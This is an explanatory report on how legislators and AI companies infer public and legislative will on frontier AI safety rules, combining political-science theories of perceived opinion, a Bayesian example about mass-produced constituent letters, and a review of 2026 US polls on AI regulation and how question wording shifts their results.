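# How Governments and AI Developers Read Public and Legislative Signals on Frontier AI Safety

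## How can a belief about public opinion change AI policy?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. Legislators and officials decide what safety rules these firms must follow, and the firms decide what further limits to put on themselves. In making these decisions, both groups have to judge what voters want, how much voters care, and what a legislature would pass. Neither group can observe these things directly, so they infer them from polls, letters, votes, donations and talk, sometimes wrongly.

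On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). In a national survey under way that same week, however, 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

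Public opinion is what people want, while legislative will is what enough legislators would vote for, and a president or governor would sign, if given the chance. Anthropic's complaint that safety had gained little traction "at the federal level" was a claim about legislative will, so it could be correct whatever voters thought. People's beliefs about public opinion and legislative will are separate from both. If most voters want more regulation and Congress does not pass it, legislators may be unaware of the demand, aware of it but convinced that it won't affect how people vote, or aware of it but moved by something else. The lack of legislation alone does not show which explanation is right.

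### The terms

A *signal* is anything a decision-maker takes as evidence of what voters or legislators want. Under this definition, a remark at a fundraising dinner is a signal if a senator draws a conclusion from it, but even a careful survey isn't one if nobody in her office opens it.

*Direction* is which side of a question people take. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or act. The 65% figure measures direction. A respondent who wants tighter AI rules may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, in which case a legislator who disappoints that respondent on AI doesn't lose their vote over it. An official can therefore know the poll numbers, believe them, and still consider the issue safe to ignore.

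A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe. A *perception gap* is the difference between measured opinion and what a decision-maker thinks opinion is. If a chief of staff guesses that 40% of the district wants stricter AI rules, and the figure in a sound poll is 65%, the gap is 25 points. Gaps in salience are harder to measure, because the way people rank issues in a survey may not predict how they will vote.

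An AI company mostly wants to know what Congress will do, which depends on what legislators believe about voters. If legislators underestimate public demand for regulation and vote accordingly, a company that reads them accurately will correctly conclude that the political climate is hostile to regulation. The company and others will then sensibly plan around that hostility, even though it results from the legislators' mistake about voters.

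Some of the mistakes probably lean in a consistent direction. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, reviewed the psychology behind second-order beliefs before measuring them. People who have to guess what others think tend to start from their own view and adjust for how those others seem different, but they usually stop too early, at the first plausible answer. They therefore overestimate how many others share their position, an error called *egocentric bias*. Talking mostly to people who agree with them makes this bias worse, because they take the agreement as confirmation. A related error is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group hold a view but each thinks the others do not.

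Mildenberger and Tingley drew on six surveys of the American and Chinese publics and American political and intellectual elites. They found egocentric bias in every group, and most respondents also underestimated support for climate action. Mildenberger and Tingley infer that leaders who want to keep power will avoid reforms they believe are unpopular, so a widespread underestimate should help keep policy from changing. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish whether anyone misjudges opinion on AI, where the public has had far less time to form views and officials have had less practice guessing them.

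### Where officials get their readings

Legislators and companies' policy staff learn most of what they know about political demand through seven channels. Some of these channels show the direction of opinion, some show how salient the issue is, and some show neither.

| Channel | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Direction across the whole population, including people who never contact an office | Wording moves answers; answering costs nothing, so polls are weak on salience |
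| Constituent mail and calls | That some people cared enough to act | Senders select themselves, and organisers can prompt or manufacture volume |
| Staff | A digest of everything that reached the office | Staff choose what to pass on, and have opinions too |
| Lobbyists | Where organised groups stand, and what other offices intend | Lobbyists work for a client and choose what to share |
| Donors | How much a group values an outcome | Money reflects wealth as well as intensity, and donors may not resemble voters |
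| Colleagues' votes | Legislative will, and indirectly how colleagues read their own voters | Party pressure, bargains and bundled bills all affect votes |
| Elections | What voters did when it counted | One ballot covers dozens of issues, so a winner can credit any of them |

Members of Congress give some items on such a list more attention than others. For *Reading the Public*, Rosner (2007) interviewed and observed six representatives, two senators, and their chiefs of staff. His cases were the Iraq war votes of 2005–2007, the sale of six American port operations to Dubai Ports World, and relations with China. Rosner had served on President Clinton's National Security Council staff before becoming a Democratic pollster, and he wanted to explain why his poll results often differed from what he heard about the same issues on Capitol Hill.

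In his explanation, members gather information from many more places than scholars had assumed, including clues that the public does not know it is giving. They try to anticipate where opinion will stand once a policy has succeeded or failed, or once the issue has become linked to identifiable people. They also treat opinion as "lumpy". Whereas a poll gives every respondent the same weight, members give extra weight to some people, including advisers, persistent complainers and those they regard as bellwethers, and discount the politically inactive and partisans of the other side.

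If Rosner is right, part of the apparent perception gap exists because pollsters estimate the opinion of all adults, while members estimate the future opinion of the people who could affect whether they keep their seats. A Republican who disregards Democrats and non-voters would therefore give somewhat less weight to a finding that majorities of both parties want more AI regulation. Members could still be wrong about the opinion they are trying to estimate, since they have no check on whether their bellwethers are reliable. The study covered only eight members, several of whom Rosner reached through friends and political contacts, so it is better evidence of how members read opinion than of how common each habit is.

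Lobbyists' role in forming legislators' beliefs about public opinion is easy to miss. Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbying works mainly as a subsidy, in which groups give policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their aims. Most other theories treat lobbying as exchange (support in return for votes) or as persuasion, and both assume that the aim is to change what a legislator prefers. The political intelligence that lobbyists supply includes news of who will vote how and which districts are restless. A small office with nobody assigned to AI may get its sense of the politics from a lobbyist who has had time to gather this information, and that sense can be accurate but limited to the people the lobbyist chose to count.

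Donors give officials a different kind of information, about how much they themselves value a policy. Rasmusen (1993) describes a model by Ball in which a government must decide how much to spend on a public good but cannot verify how much an interest group values it. The group's cash transfers, which Rasmusen calls "effectively bribes", are evidence of that value. Allowing them can leave society better or worse off, depending on the numbers in the model, because the government learns how much the group values the good but may also overspend to please it. In either case, the transfers are evidence about the group, so the model does not support inferring from a large AI-industry donation that voters are unenthusiastic about regulation.

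### Three accounts of how beliefs reach policy

A *perception-driven account* explains a policy decision by what the decision-maker believed about public opinion or political will, whether or not the belief was true. Political science has three well-known accounts of this kind, which place the belief at different points in the process.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about why governments take up some subjects and leave others alone. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people want solved, worked-out policy proposals, and politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) still uses this scheme and places elections, interest-group advocacy and changes in public mood in the politics stream. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a proposal can get onto the agenda. For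 AI, an accident might supply the problem and a draft bill the proposal. Whether anyone then works to pass the bill depends partly on what officials think the public will accept.

Kingdon calls what they sense the *national mood*. Hudson, in *National Mood*, quotes his definition, in which "a rather large number of people out in the country" are thinking along similar lines, and notes that the mood does not reduce to opinion polls. This fits how politicians talk, but it makes the idea hard to test. If mood is something other than poll results, a poll showing 65% for more regulation does not refute an official who says the mood is against it, and it is not obvious what would. A study that Hudson quotes also found that political leaders both sense the national mood and invoke it to block policy change. An official who talks about the political climate may therefore be reporting a belief or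 using the claim to win an argument, and listeners can't tell which from the words alone.

The second account ties officials' beliefs to their wish to survive the next election. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, asked whether American policy moves when public opinion moves, and described two routes by which it could. Elections can replace the people in office. Or the people already in office can work out what current opinion means for their future, mostly their electoral future, and shift before the voters make them. The authors call this *rational anticipation*. They built measures of policy activity for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and modelled how liberal policy was as a joint result of both routes. In simplified form:

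policy = a × (who holds office) + b × (opinion, as officeholders anticipate its effects)

Policy responded to changes in opinion in all four institutions. The strength and route of the response varied, as one would expect when some officials face voters every two years and judges never do. DiLeo's *Dynamic Representation in the United States* applies the same two routes to state governors, challenging a view of governors as innovators who act on their own initiative. This extension is useful for AI policy because states have passed much of the American law on AI.

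Misreadings enter through the second term of the formula. The 1995 result shows that policy follows changes in measured opinion, which suggests that officials detect those changes tolerably well, but they can still misjudge the level of opinion. An official who always believes the public is ten points more hostile to regulation than it is will still move in the right direction when opinion moves, but will always stop ten points short. The result also concerns what Stimson and colleagues call the electorate's "global policy preference", which is roughly a general taste for more or less liberal government. A politician who reads that preference well may have very little idea what her voters think about safety tests for AI models, a subject on which many of them have never been asked anything.

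*Dynamic Opinion Representation* (Holmberg 1997) raises a more basic objection, that researchers in this field usually ask how opinion affects policy and neglect how policy and the views of elites affect opinion. If party leaders and AI companies help shape what voters think about AI, then an official who follows the polls is partly following her own side's earlier messages. Policy can also push opinion in the opposite direction. In Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model, people ask for more of something until government supplies it, and then ask for less. On that view, an answer of "too little regulation" measures the gap between how much regulation a person wants and how much he thinks exists. After an AI law passed, the share of people giving that answer could fall without anyone having changed their mind about the risks, and legislators could easily mistake the drop for a backlash.

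The third account concerns salience and gives interest groups an active part. *Outside lobbying* means appealing to the public to put pressure on officials, through letters, calls, advertising or protest, whereas inside lobbying means talking to the officials themselves. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policymakers about issues ranging from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor. Kollman argued that groups make public appeals to show legislators that people care, whereas many scholars had thought they did so chiefly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members.

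A legislator can learn from a poll which side the public favors, but has trouble learning how much people care. Getting thousands of people to write or march takes money and effort, though much less where people are already worried. A group whose cause the public doesn't care about will therefore tend not to try, or will try and visibly fail. When thousands do write or march, the legislator can infer that the issue matters somewhat to her voters. Their action is a *costly signal*, meaning one that is informative because people who did not care would not spend the money and effort. Rasmusen describes a related model of political protest by Lohmann, in which a politician cannot gather information himself and some citizens know more than he does about the value of changing a policy.

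*Outside lobbying*, Kollman's dissertation, compared the positions of more than 60 interest groups with public opinion data. It found that groups in general agreement with the public used outside lobbying (appeals to the public) more than other groups did. The book based on the dissertation reports the same tendency, with a number of exceptions. It also reports that group leaders make these appeals when they *perceive* that their position is popular, so the signal a legislator reads depends on the leaders' beliefs about public opinion. A group that wrongly thinks its position is unpopular may stay quiet, and the legislator may then mistake its silence for indifference.

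All of this evidence comes from the 1990s, when sending a letter to Congress took a stamp and part of an evening. Kollman's inference holds only as long as contacting Congress takes real effort.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that her district cares strongly about AI safety. Her office then receives a flood of letters asking for stricter rules. She puts the chance of such a flood at 80% if the district cares strongly and 10% if it does not, in which case a single energetic group might have been organising there.

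Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

In a hundred districts like hers, voters in twenty would care strongly, and voters in sixteen of those would send their legislator a flood of mail. Voters in the other eighty would not care strongly, but those in eight would send a flood anyway. Of the twenty-four legislators who received one, sixteen, or two in three, would represent voters who care strongly.

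Suppose software can now write the letters at almost no cost, so that an indifferent district produces a flood with probability 0.6. The probability that a flood comes from a district that cares is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%. Out of 100 districts, 16 would still send genuine floods, but 48 indifferent ones would send floods too. The legislator receives the same number of letters with the same words in them, yet her belief hardly moves from the 20% she started with. If she would back a safety bill only when she thought it more likely than not that her voters cared, the letters would have won her vote before but would not now.

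The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which fell from 8 (0.8 against 0.1) to 1.33 (0.8 against 0.6). At a ratio of 1, a flood would be equally likely from either sort of district and would carry no information. She therefore learns little from volume unless she has an idea of how much an indifferent district would produce.

An empty mailbox also becomes weaker evidence once easily produced letters are common. Before, it was strong evidence of indifference and would have cut her estimate from 20% to about 5%. Now it would cut her estimate only to about 11%.

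The legislator does not know the true probabilities and can err in either direction. If generated letters have become common and she has not noticed, she will put the probability at 67% when the evidence supports 25%, and may vote for a bill because of public concern that does not exist. She could also read so many stories about fake letters that she stays at 25% when the letters are real and the evidence supports 67%, in which case the constituents who wrote will have wasted their effort. Someone who wanted her to ignore her mail could therefore make her suspicious of it without forging any letters.

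She can recover some of what she has lost by finding a signal that still takes effort to send. Suppose that two hundred residents also attend a weekday meeting in person, and that this is eight times as likely in a district that cares strongly as in one that does not. Her odds that the district cares strongly rise from 1 to 3 (25%) to 8 to 3 (about 73%). Multiplying the odds by eight is valid only if the turnout is separate evidence from the letters. If one organisation generated the letters and also bused in the residents, she has counted part of the same campaign twice.

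The example concerns only salience. The letters might convince her that the district cares about AI, but she would still need to know whether the people who did not write agree with those who did.

### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

None of this shows that beliefs about public opinion decide AI policy. A legislator who votes against a safety bill, or a company that loosens a commitment, may have reasons unrelated to the public. An explanation based on beliefs about public opinion has to explain the decision better than those reasons do.

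The simplest alternative explanation for a vote is that the legislator judged the policy on its merits. A senator may oppose licensing for frontier models because she thinks a licensing office would fail to spot the dangerous ones. Evidence that 80% of her voters support licensing would not change her vote, but a better test for dangerous models might. Ideology is another explanation. A member who has resisted federal regulation of banks, power plants and drugs for twenty years may resist it for AI regardless of what he believes about public opinion, and an observer could have predicted his vote from that earlier record.

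Donors may also account for a vote. If so, members with similar districts and records should vote differently depending on who funds them. This explanation is hard to separate from perception. Money can buy a vote outright, but in Ball's model it also works by informing the government, and in Hall and Deardorff's theory the help lobbyists give legislators includes political intelligence. If industry donors persuade a member that regulation is unpopular and she votes against it for that reason, her vote results from both donor influence and her perception of public opinion.

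Federal inaction could also come from concern about competition with China, because some believe safety rules would slow American firms while Chinese firms carried on. Anthropic's announcement describes a policy environment that had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that shift could explain the inaction even if nobody misjudged voters. If competition is the real reason, decisions should change in response to news about Chinese models but not to changes in domestic polls.

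In a similar exercise for climate policy, Mildenberger and Tingley list the usual explanations for inaction, which include powerful business opponents, missing global institutions, conflict over who bears the costs, and weak salience. Weak salience can itself be a perception-driven explanation. If voters do not care much about climate and officials know it, then the officials' correct belief about opinion is driving the decision. An explanation is perception-driven if a different belief, with everything else the same, would have led to a different decision, even when the belief officials held was correct.

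That is a demanding condition, and three kinds of evidence bear on it.

One kind of evidence that a belief about public opinion changed a decision is a record of the belief made beforehand, such as a dated memo, a private forecast, or a staff member's survey answer. Afterwards, "the politics made it impossible" is a comfortable explanation because it blames none of the people who decided. An early record shows that the belief was not invented later as an excuse, but it does not prove that the belief affected the decision. Because of egocentric bias, people who dislike regulation tend to believe that others dislike it too, so their own dislike could produce both the recorded belief and the vote.

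Better evidence would be a decision that changes after the belief has changed. Ideally, an experiment would give accurate district polling to a random selection of legislative offices and compare their votes with those of the other offices. Mildenberger and Tingley ran a similar experiment with survey respondents, whose support for climate policies rose once they had updated their beliefs about what other people thought. Telling a researcher that you support a policy is much easier than voting for it in Congress, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but provides little evidence of its strength among legislators. Without an experiment, the nearest substitute is a political surprise, such as an unexpectedly lopsided vote, that changes beliefs about the politics but leaves the technical evidence, the donors and competition with China roughly the same. Clean cases are rare because surprising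 votes tend to coincide with other news.

The remaining test compares public reasons with private records, such as board minutes, internal messages and emails, which sometimes come out through lawsuits or legislative inquiries. If a company publicly blames the political climate but its executives wrote to each other mainly about cost and a competitor's release date, the perception-driven account loses most of its support. It gains some if their private messages focus on a hostile Congress, as the announcement did. As with the letters, the public statement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because a decision-maker who only needed a reason would quite often cite the political climate too. A worried message to a colleague, written before anyone had to explain anything, is much stronger evidence that the worry was real.

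## What does the public say about AI safety rules, and how much depends on the question?

Showing that officials misread the public requires comparing their guesses with measured public opinion. In American surveys, far more people want stricter AI rules than looser ones, but the level of support varies with the question. Support for some form of government oversight ranges from just under 60% to just under 90%, and support for working with other countries on AI can drop to half.

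### The main surveys of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the plainest question. Between 17 February and 20 March, it asked 1,330 adult citizens whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and only 8% "too much". The wording names no danger, company or proposal, so it does little to push people either way. But the answers don't distinguish people thinking of fake videos from people thinking of a model that escapes human control.

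Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which prints both waves of the survey in full, reports that 68% answered "too little" when the center repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July. A change that small could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. A legislator who heard much more anger about data centers in July than in March would therefore have been wrong to conclude that demand for AI regulation had also jumped.

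Two other polls, with different samples and wording, produced results close to Annenberg's. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, asked whether the government should do more or the companies should regulate themselves, and 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more. Annenberg's summer figures were 80% and 58%. Because the three results are so close, it is fairly safe to say that roughly four in five Democrats and three in five Republicans want more government regulation in general. Support among independents is less certain. Annenberg's press summary gives 72% for its spring wave,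 while its detailed tables give 61%, based on only 162 people.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. About 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This question doesn't measure support for rules, since a person can think AI is developing too quickly and still distrust every proposed law.

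*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from the survey company Verasight, reports that 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. These are among the highest figures any pollster obtained in 2026, and the section on wording explains part of the reason.

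In a September Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*.

### Who paid for the poll

An *advocacy poll* is commissioned by a group with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it argues for AI safety regulation, so its polls are advocacy polls. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

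| Survey | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (independent) | 17 Feb–20 March; 1,330 adult citizens | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
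| Verasight (self-funded) | 18–19 June; 1,690 adults | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, as told by WSHU (independent) | September; voters | More likely to vote for a candidate who backs stricter guardrails? | Nearly three-quarters |
| AP-NORC, as told by Labow (independent) | 24–28 Sept; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly |
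| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (independent) | 7–15 Oct; 1,000 likely Georgia voters | Should government do more, or companies regulate themselves? | Nearly 70% government |

A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the issue. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%, a slightly smaller share than the Georgia newspaper found with a similar contrast. The institute also had the polling firm YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023, and reports that the answers closely matched. But a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline. The institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible", and on mandatory standards they were, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favor. Annenberg's plainer question produced a gap of 22 points between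 the parties. Republicans may well dislike "regulation" in general but still support a rule against AI systems that help build bioweapons, which the institute's answer option mentioned.

Sampling matters too. Annenberg and AP-NORC use randomly selected panels. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, and weighting by age or past vote can't correct for other differences between people who join and people who don't. The results on age conflict. In the institute's survey, 73% of people over 64 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In Annenberg's summer wave, younger people were more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of those over 64. The difference may come from the panels or from the questions. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) describes a survey of voters drawn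 at random from a national voter file. There too, older voters were more likely to call AI regulation urgent, so opt-in recruitment can't be the whole explanation.

### How wording moves the answers

The AI Policy Institute's own survey is one of the clearest examples of how support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. In the survey, 57% chose a local ban on data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban was 19 points lower, at 38%, when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

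The effect was even larger for frontier AI. One proposal would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, or that only 21% would. Both figures come from the same voters on the same two days, but the second is more useful to a legislator if mandatory standards are also an option.

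Pollsters can also make the alternative more appealing by adding popular benefits to it. In the institute's data-center question, the guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, so it is unclear how many people chose the option for its AI safety content. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, asked people to choose between a moratorium on data-center construction and "clear rules" that came with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills. The rules won 57%, but some of that support may have come from the protection against higher bills.

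Trade-off questions ask people to rank two good things. In Balara's poll, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, 80% favored careful development and 20% favored rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% favored safe and responsible development and 23% favored staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

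People put safety first when a pollster makes them choose, but they also value innovation and competing with China. When AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority on its own, about half called technological innovation highly important and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does, and that very few want to stop AI altogether. None of the questions told respondents how much a safety rule would reduce innovation or a lead over China, so the answers don't show how much of either they would give up for safety.

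Support for international cooperation on AI can fall considerably when a question offers a reasonable alternative. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, found 77% in favor of a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards and found 55% in favor and 26% against. Fox asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, which gave people who value national independence an answer they could choose with pride, and the split was 51% to 49%.

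The wording of a question matters as much as the answer options. In a poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When the progressive pollster Data for Progress and the advocacy group Guardrails Action asked likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio whether AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's survival, between 60% and 65% agreed, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). The two results need not conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can honestly agree that it could eventually happen and deny that the risk is high. But a press release quoting only one result would leave a very different impression from one quoting only the other.

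Polls on AI safety rules find some of their highest support when they ask people whether they agree with a single attractive statement. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements in general, and this one mentioned neither a cost nor a way to build the switch. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters want presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Voters would say yes to that whether they cared only about jobs or only about dangerous models.

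Verasight's numbers are also high because its results for the regulation items include nobody who was unsure. The four answers it reports, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%. On other questions, many people said they were unsure or didn't know enough to answer. Asked who should have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A person who knows little about AI models may sensibly want an expert to inspect them, so the 89% still has meaning, but it includes many people who have never thought about what an inspection would involve.

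People can want the federal government to lead on AI regulation and still want states to act in the meantime, so asking who should lead can also mislead about support for *preemption*, meaning federal law overriding state law. In Annenberg's spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. An opponent of state laws could cite the 52%, but when the AI Policy Institute offered voters the option of barring states from regulating AI, just 16% chose it, while 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

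### When respondents hear the other side

Most polls ask for people's opinions based on whatever they already know. The Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what they would think after a short debate. It gives respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a proposal before asking for their opinion. Experts from each side review the text before respondents see it.

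*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025, on AI programs that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or health care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79% supported a government test before such programs go into use, and 78% supported audits of those already running.

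At least 36% of respondents must have found both sides convincing, since 59% and 77% found even the weakest argument on each side convincing, and those figures add up to 136%. So the majority for regulation did not depend on people being unaware of the objections. However, the survey used opt-in panels, and it can't show how many minds the arguments changed because it did not ask for a verdict beforehand. It also presented good arguments once, in a calm setting, which is an easier test of support than a campaign that repeats one alarming claim for six weeks.

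A January poll reported by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, is weak evidence of what the public thinks about AI safety rules. Of 1,000 Americans polled, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating "human-made expression that uses AI", such as a satirical video of a senator. If the second question is shortened to "government regulation", the public can seem equally afraid of AI and of rules for it. The question suits FIRE's stake in free speech, but a law that makes a developer test a model for help with bioweapons would not regulate any such expression.

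### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 published polls with very different results. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions against those risks. In the summer of 2024, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, the AI Policy Institute published three polls of Californians, in which 59%, 65% and 70% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll in which 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

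| What the question told people | AI Policy Institute | California Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests of advanced AI | Creates a state agency that determines how companies can develop AI models |
| Who faces a penalty | Developers whose models cause catastrophic harm after they failed to take appropriate precautions | Small startups that do not carry out orders from state bureaucrats |
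| What might follow | Liability for catastrophic harm | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California |
| What it left out | Costs to companies and to the state economy | Catastrophic harm and safety testing |

Most Californians in 2024 probably had no prior opinion of the bill, so they had to rely on the question alone. The institute's version describes a careless company that causes a catastrophe, and few people want to defend such a company. The Chamber's version invites sympathy for a small business facing enormous fines, although the bill's thresholds were based on training costs of more than $100 million, far beyond what small startups spend. The Chamber's version also includes an argument against the bill and none for it.

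Any of these differences could have produced part of the 31 to 42 point gap. The published polls can't show how much each one contributed, because their wordings differ in several ways at once. To measure that, a pollster would have to give randomly chosen groups descriptions that differ in only one element, such as "small startups" in place of "developers". In the institute's data-center experiment, changing only the alternative to the ban moved opinion by 19 points, so two or three differences of that kind could easily have turned a majority for SB 1047 into a plurality against it.

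The polls were of some use to a governor's staff. The institute's polls suggested that a plain account of the bill's purpose would be popular, and the Chamber's suggested which attacks might work if opponents spent money on them. Few voters had a settled opinion about SB 1047, so neither side's polling could reveal one.

### Why 80% support may put little pressure on a legislator

All of the figures so far measure which way opinion leans. Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others, is harder to measure because a respondent can call any number of issues urgent. In Balara's poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but they could say so without ranking AI above other concerns, such as rent.

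Far fewer people choose AI when a question makes them rank issues. In October 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about the single biggest factor in people's vote in the coming midterms. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 40% named the cost of living, 28% democracy and democratic norms, 14% immigration and 9% crime. The remaining 9% or so covers every other subject and people who gave no answer, so at most a small minority could have named AI. The poll is a year older than the October 2026 surveys, and AI became a much more prominent campaign subject in between. It still shows that a widely shared concern can be the top issue for very few people.

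Quinnipiac's question about candidates falls somewhere between these two methods. It mentions voting but describes candidates only by their position on AI. Real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as taxes, and a Republican who prefers guardrails is unlikely to vote for a Democrat for that reason alone.

In Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, says support is broad because most people do not work in AI and see nothing to lose from regulating it. If he is right, this also helps explain why the support may be shallow, since people seldom organise around a policy that does them no harm and has no benefits they can see.

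Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80% want stricter AI rules and 20% do not. Suppose also that 2% of the supporters, or 1,600 people, would switch their vote over the issue, and that 5% of the opponents, or 1,000 people, would do the same, because some of them have work or investments that depend on AI. A legislator who backs the rules then gains a net 600 votes, or 0.6% of the total. This advantage matters only in a close race, despite the four-to-one majority, and a well-funded opponent might take it away with advertising on another subject.

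Voters also can't punish one party over AI by choosing the other if they see no difference between the two. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Donald Trump, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight policy areas it tested. This could change quickly if one party adopted the issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, argues that either party could gain if it convinced the public that it had the right approach.

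Data centers are the most likely exception, because they bring the subject to a particular town and its planning meeting. The 44% who strongly opposed a nearby data center in Annenberg's summer survey had an obvious place to complain and a local official to blame. Any pressure legislators feel from this is mostly about land, water and electricity bills.

### Preferences across seven countries

American polls can't show whether these attitudes are peculiar to the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which avoids some of the wording problems described above. Each respondent saw two imaginary regulatory proposals and picked one. The proposals varied at random in their aim (innovation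 or safety), who was in charge (the government or technology firms), and whether regulation was national or international. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal without asking about it directly.

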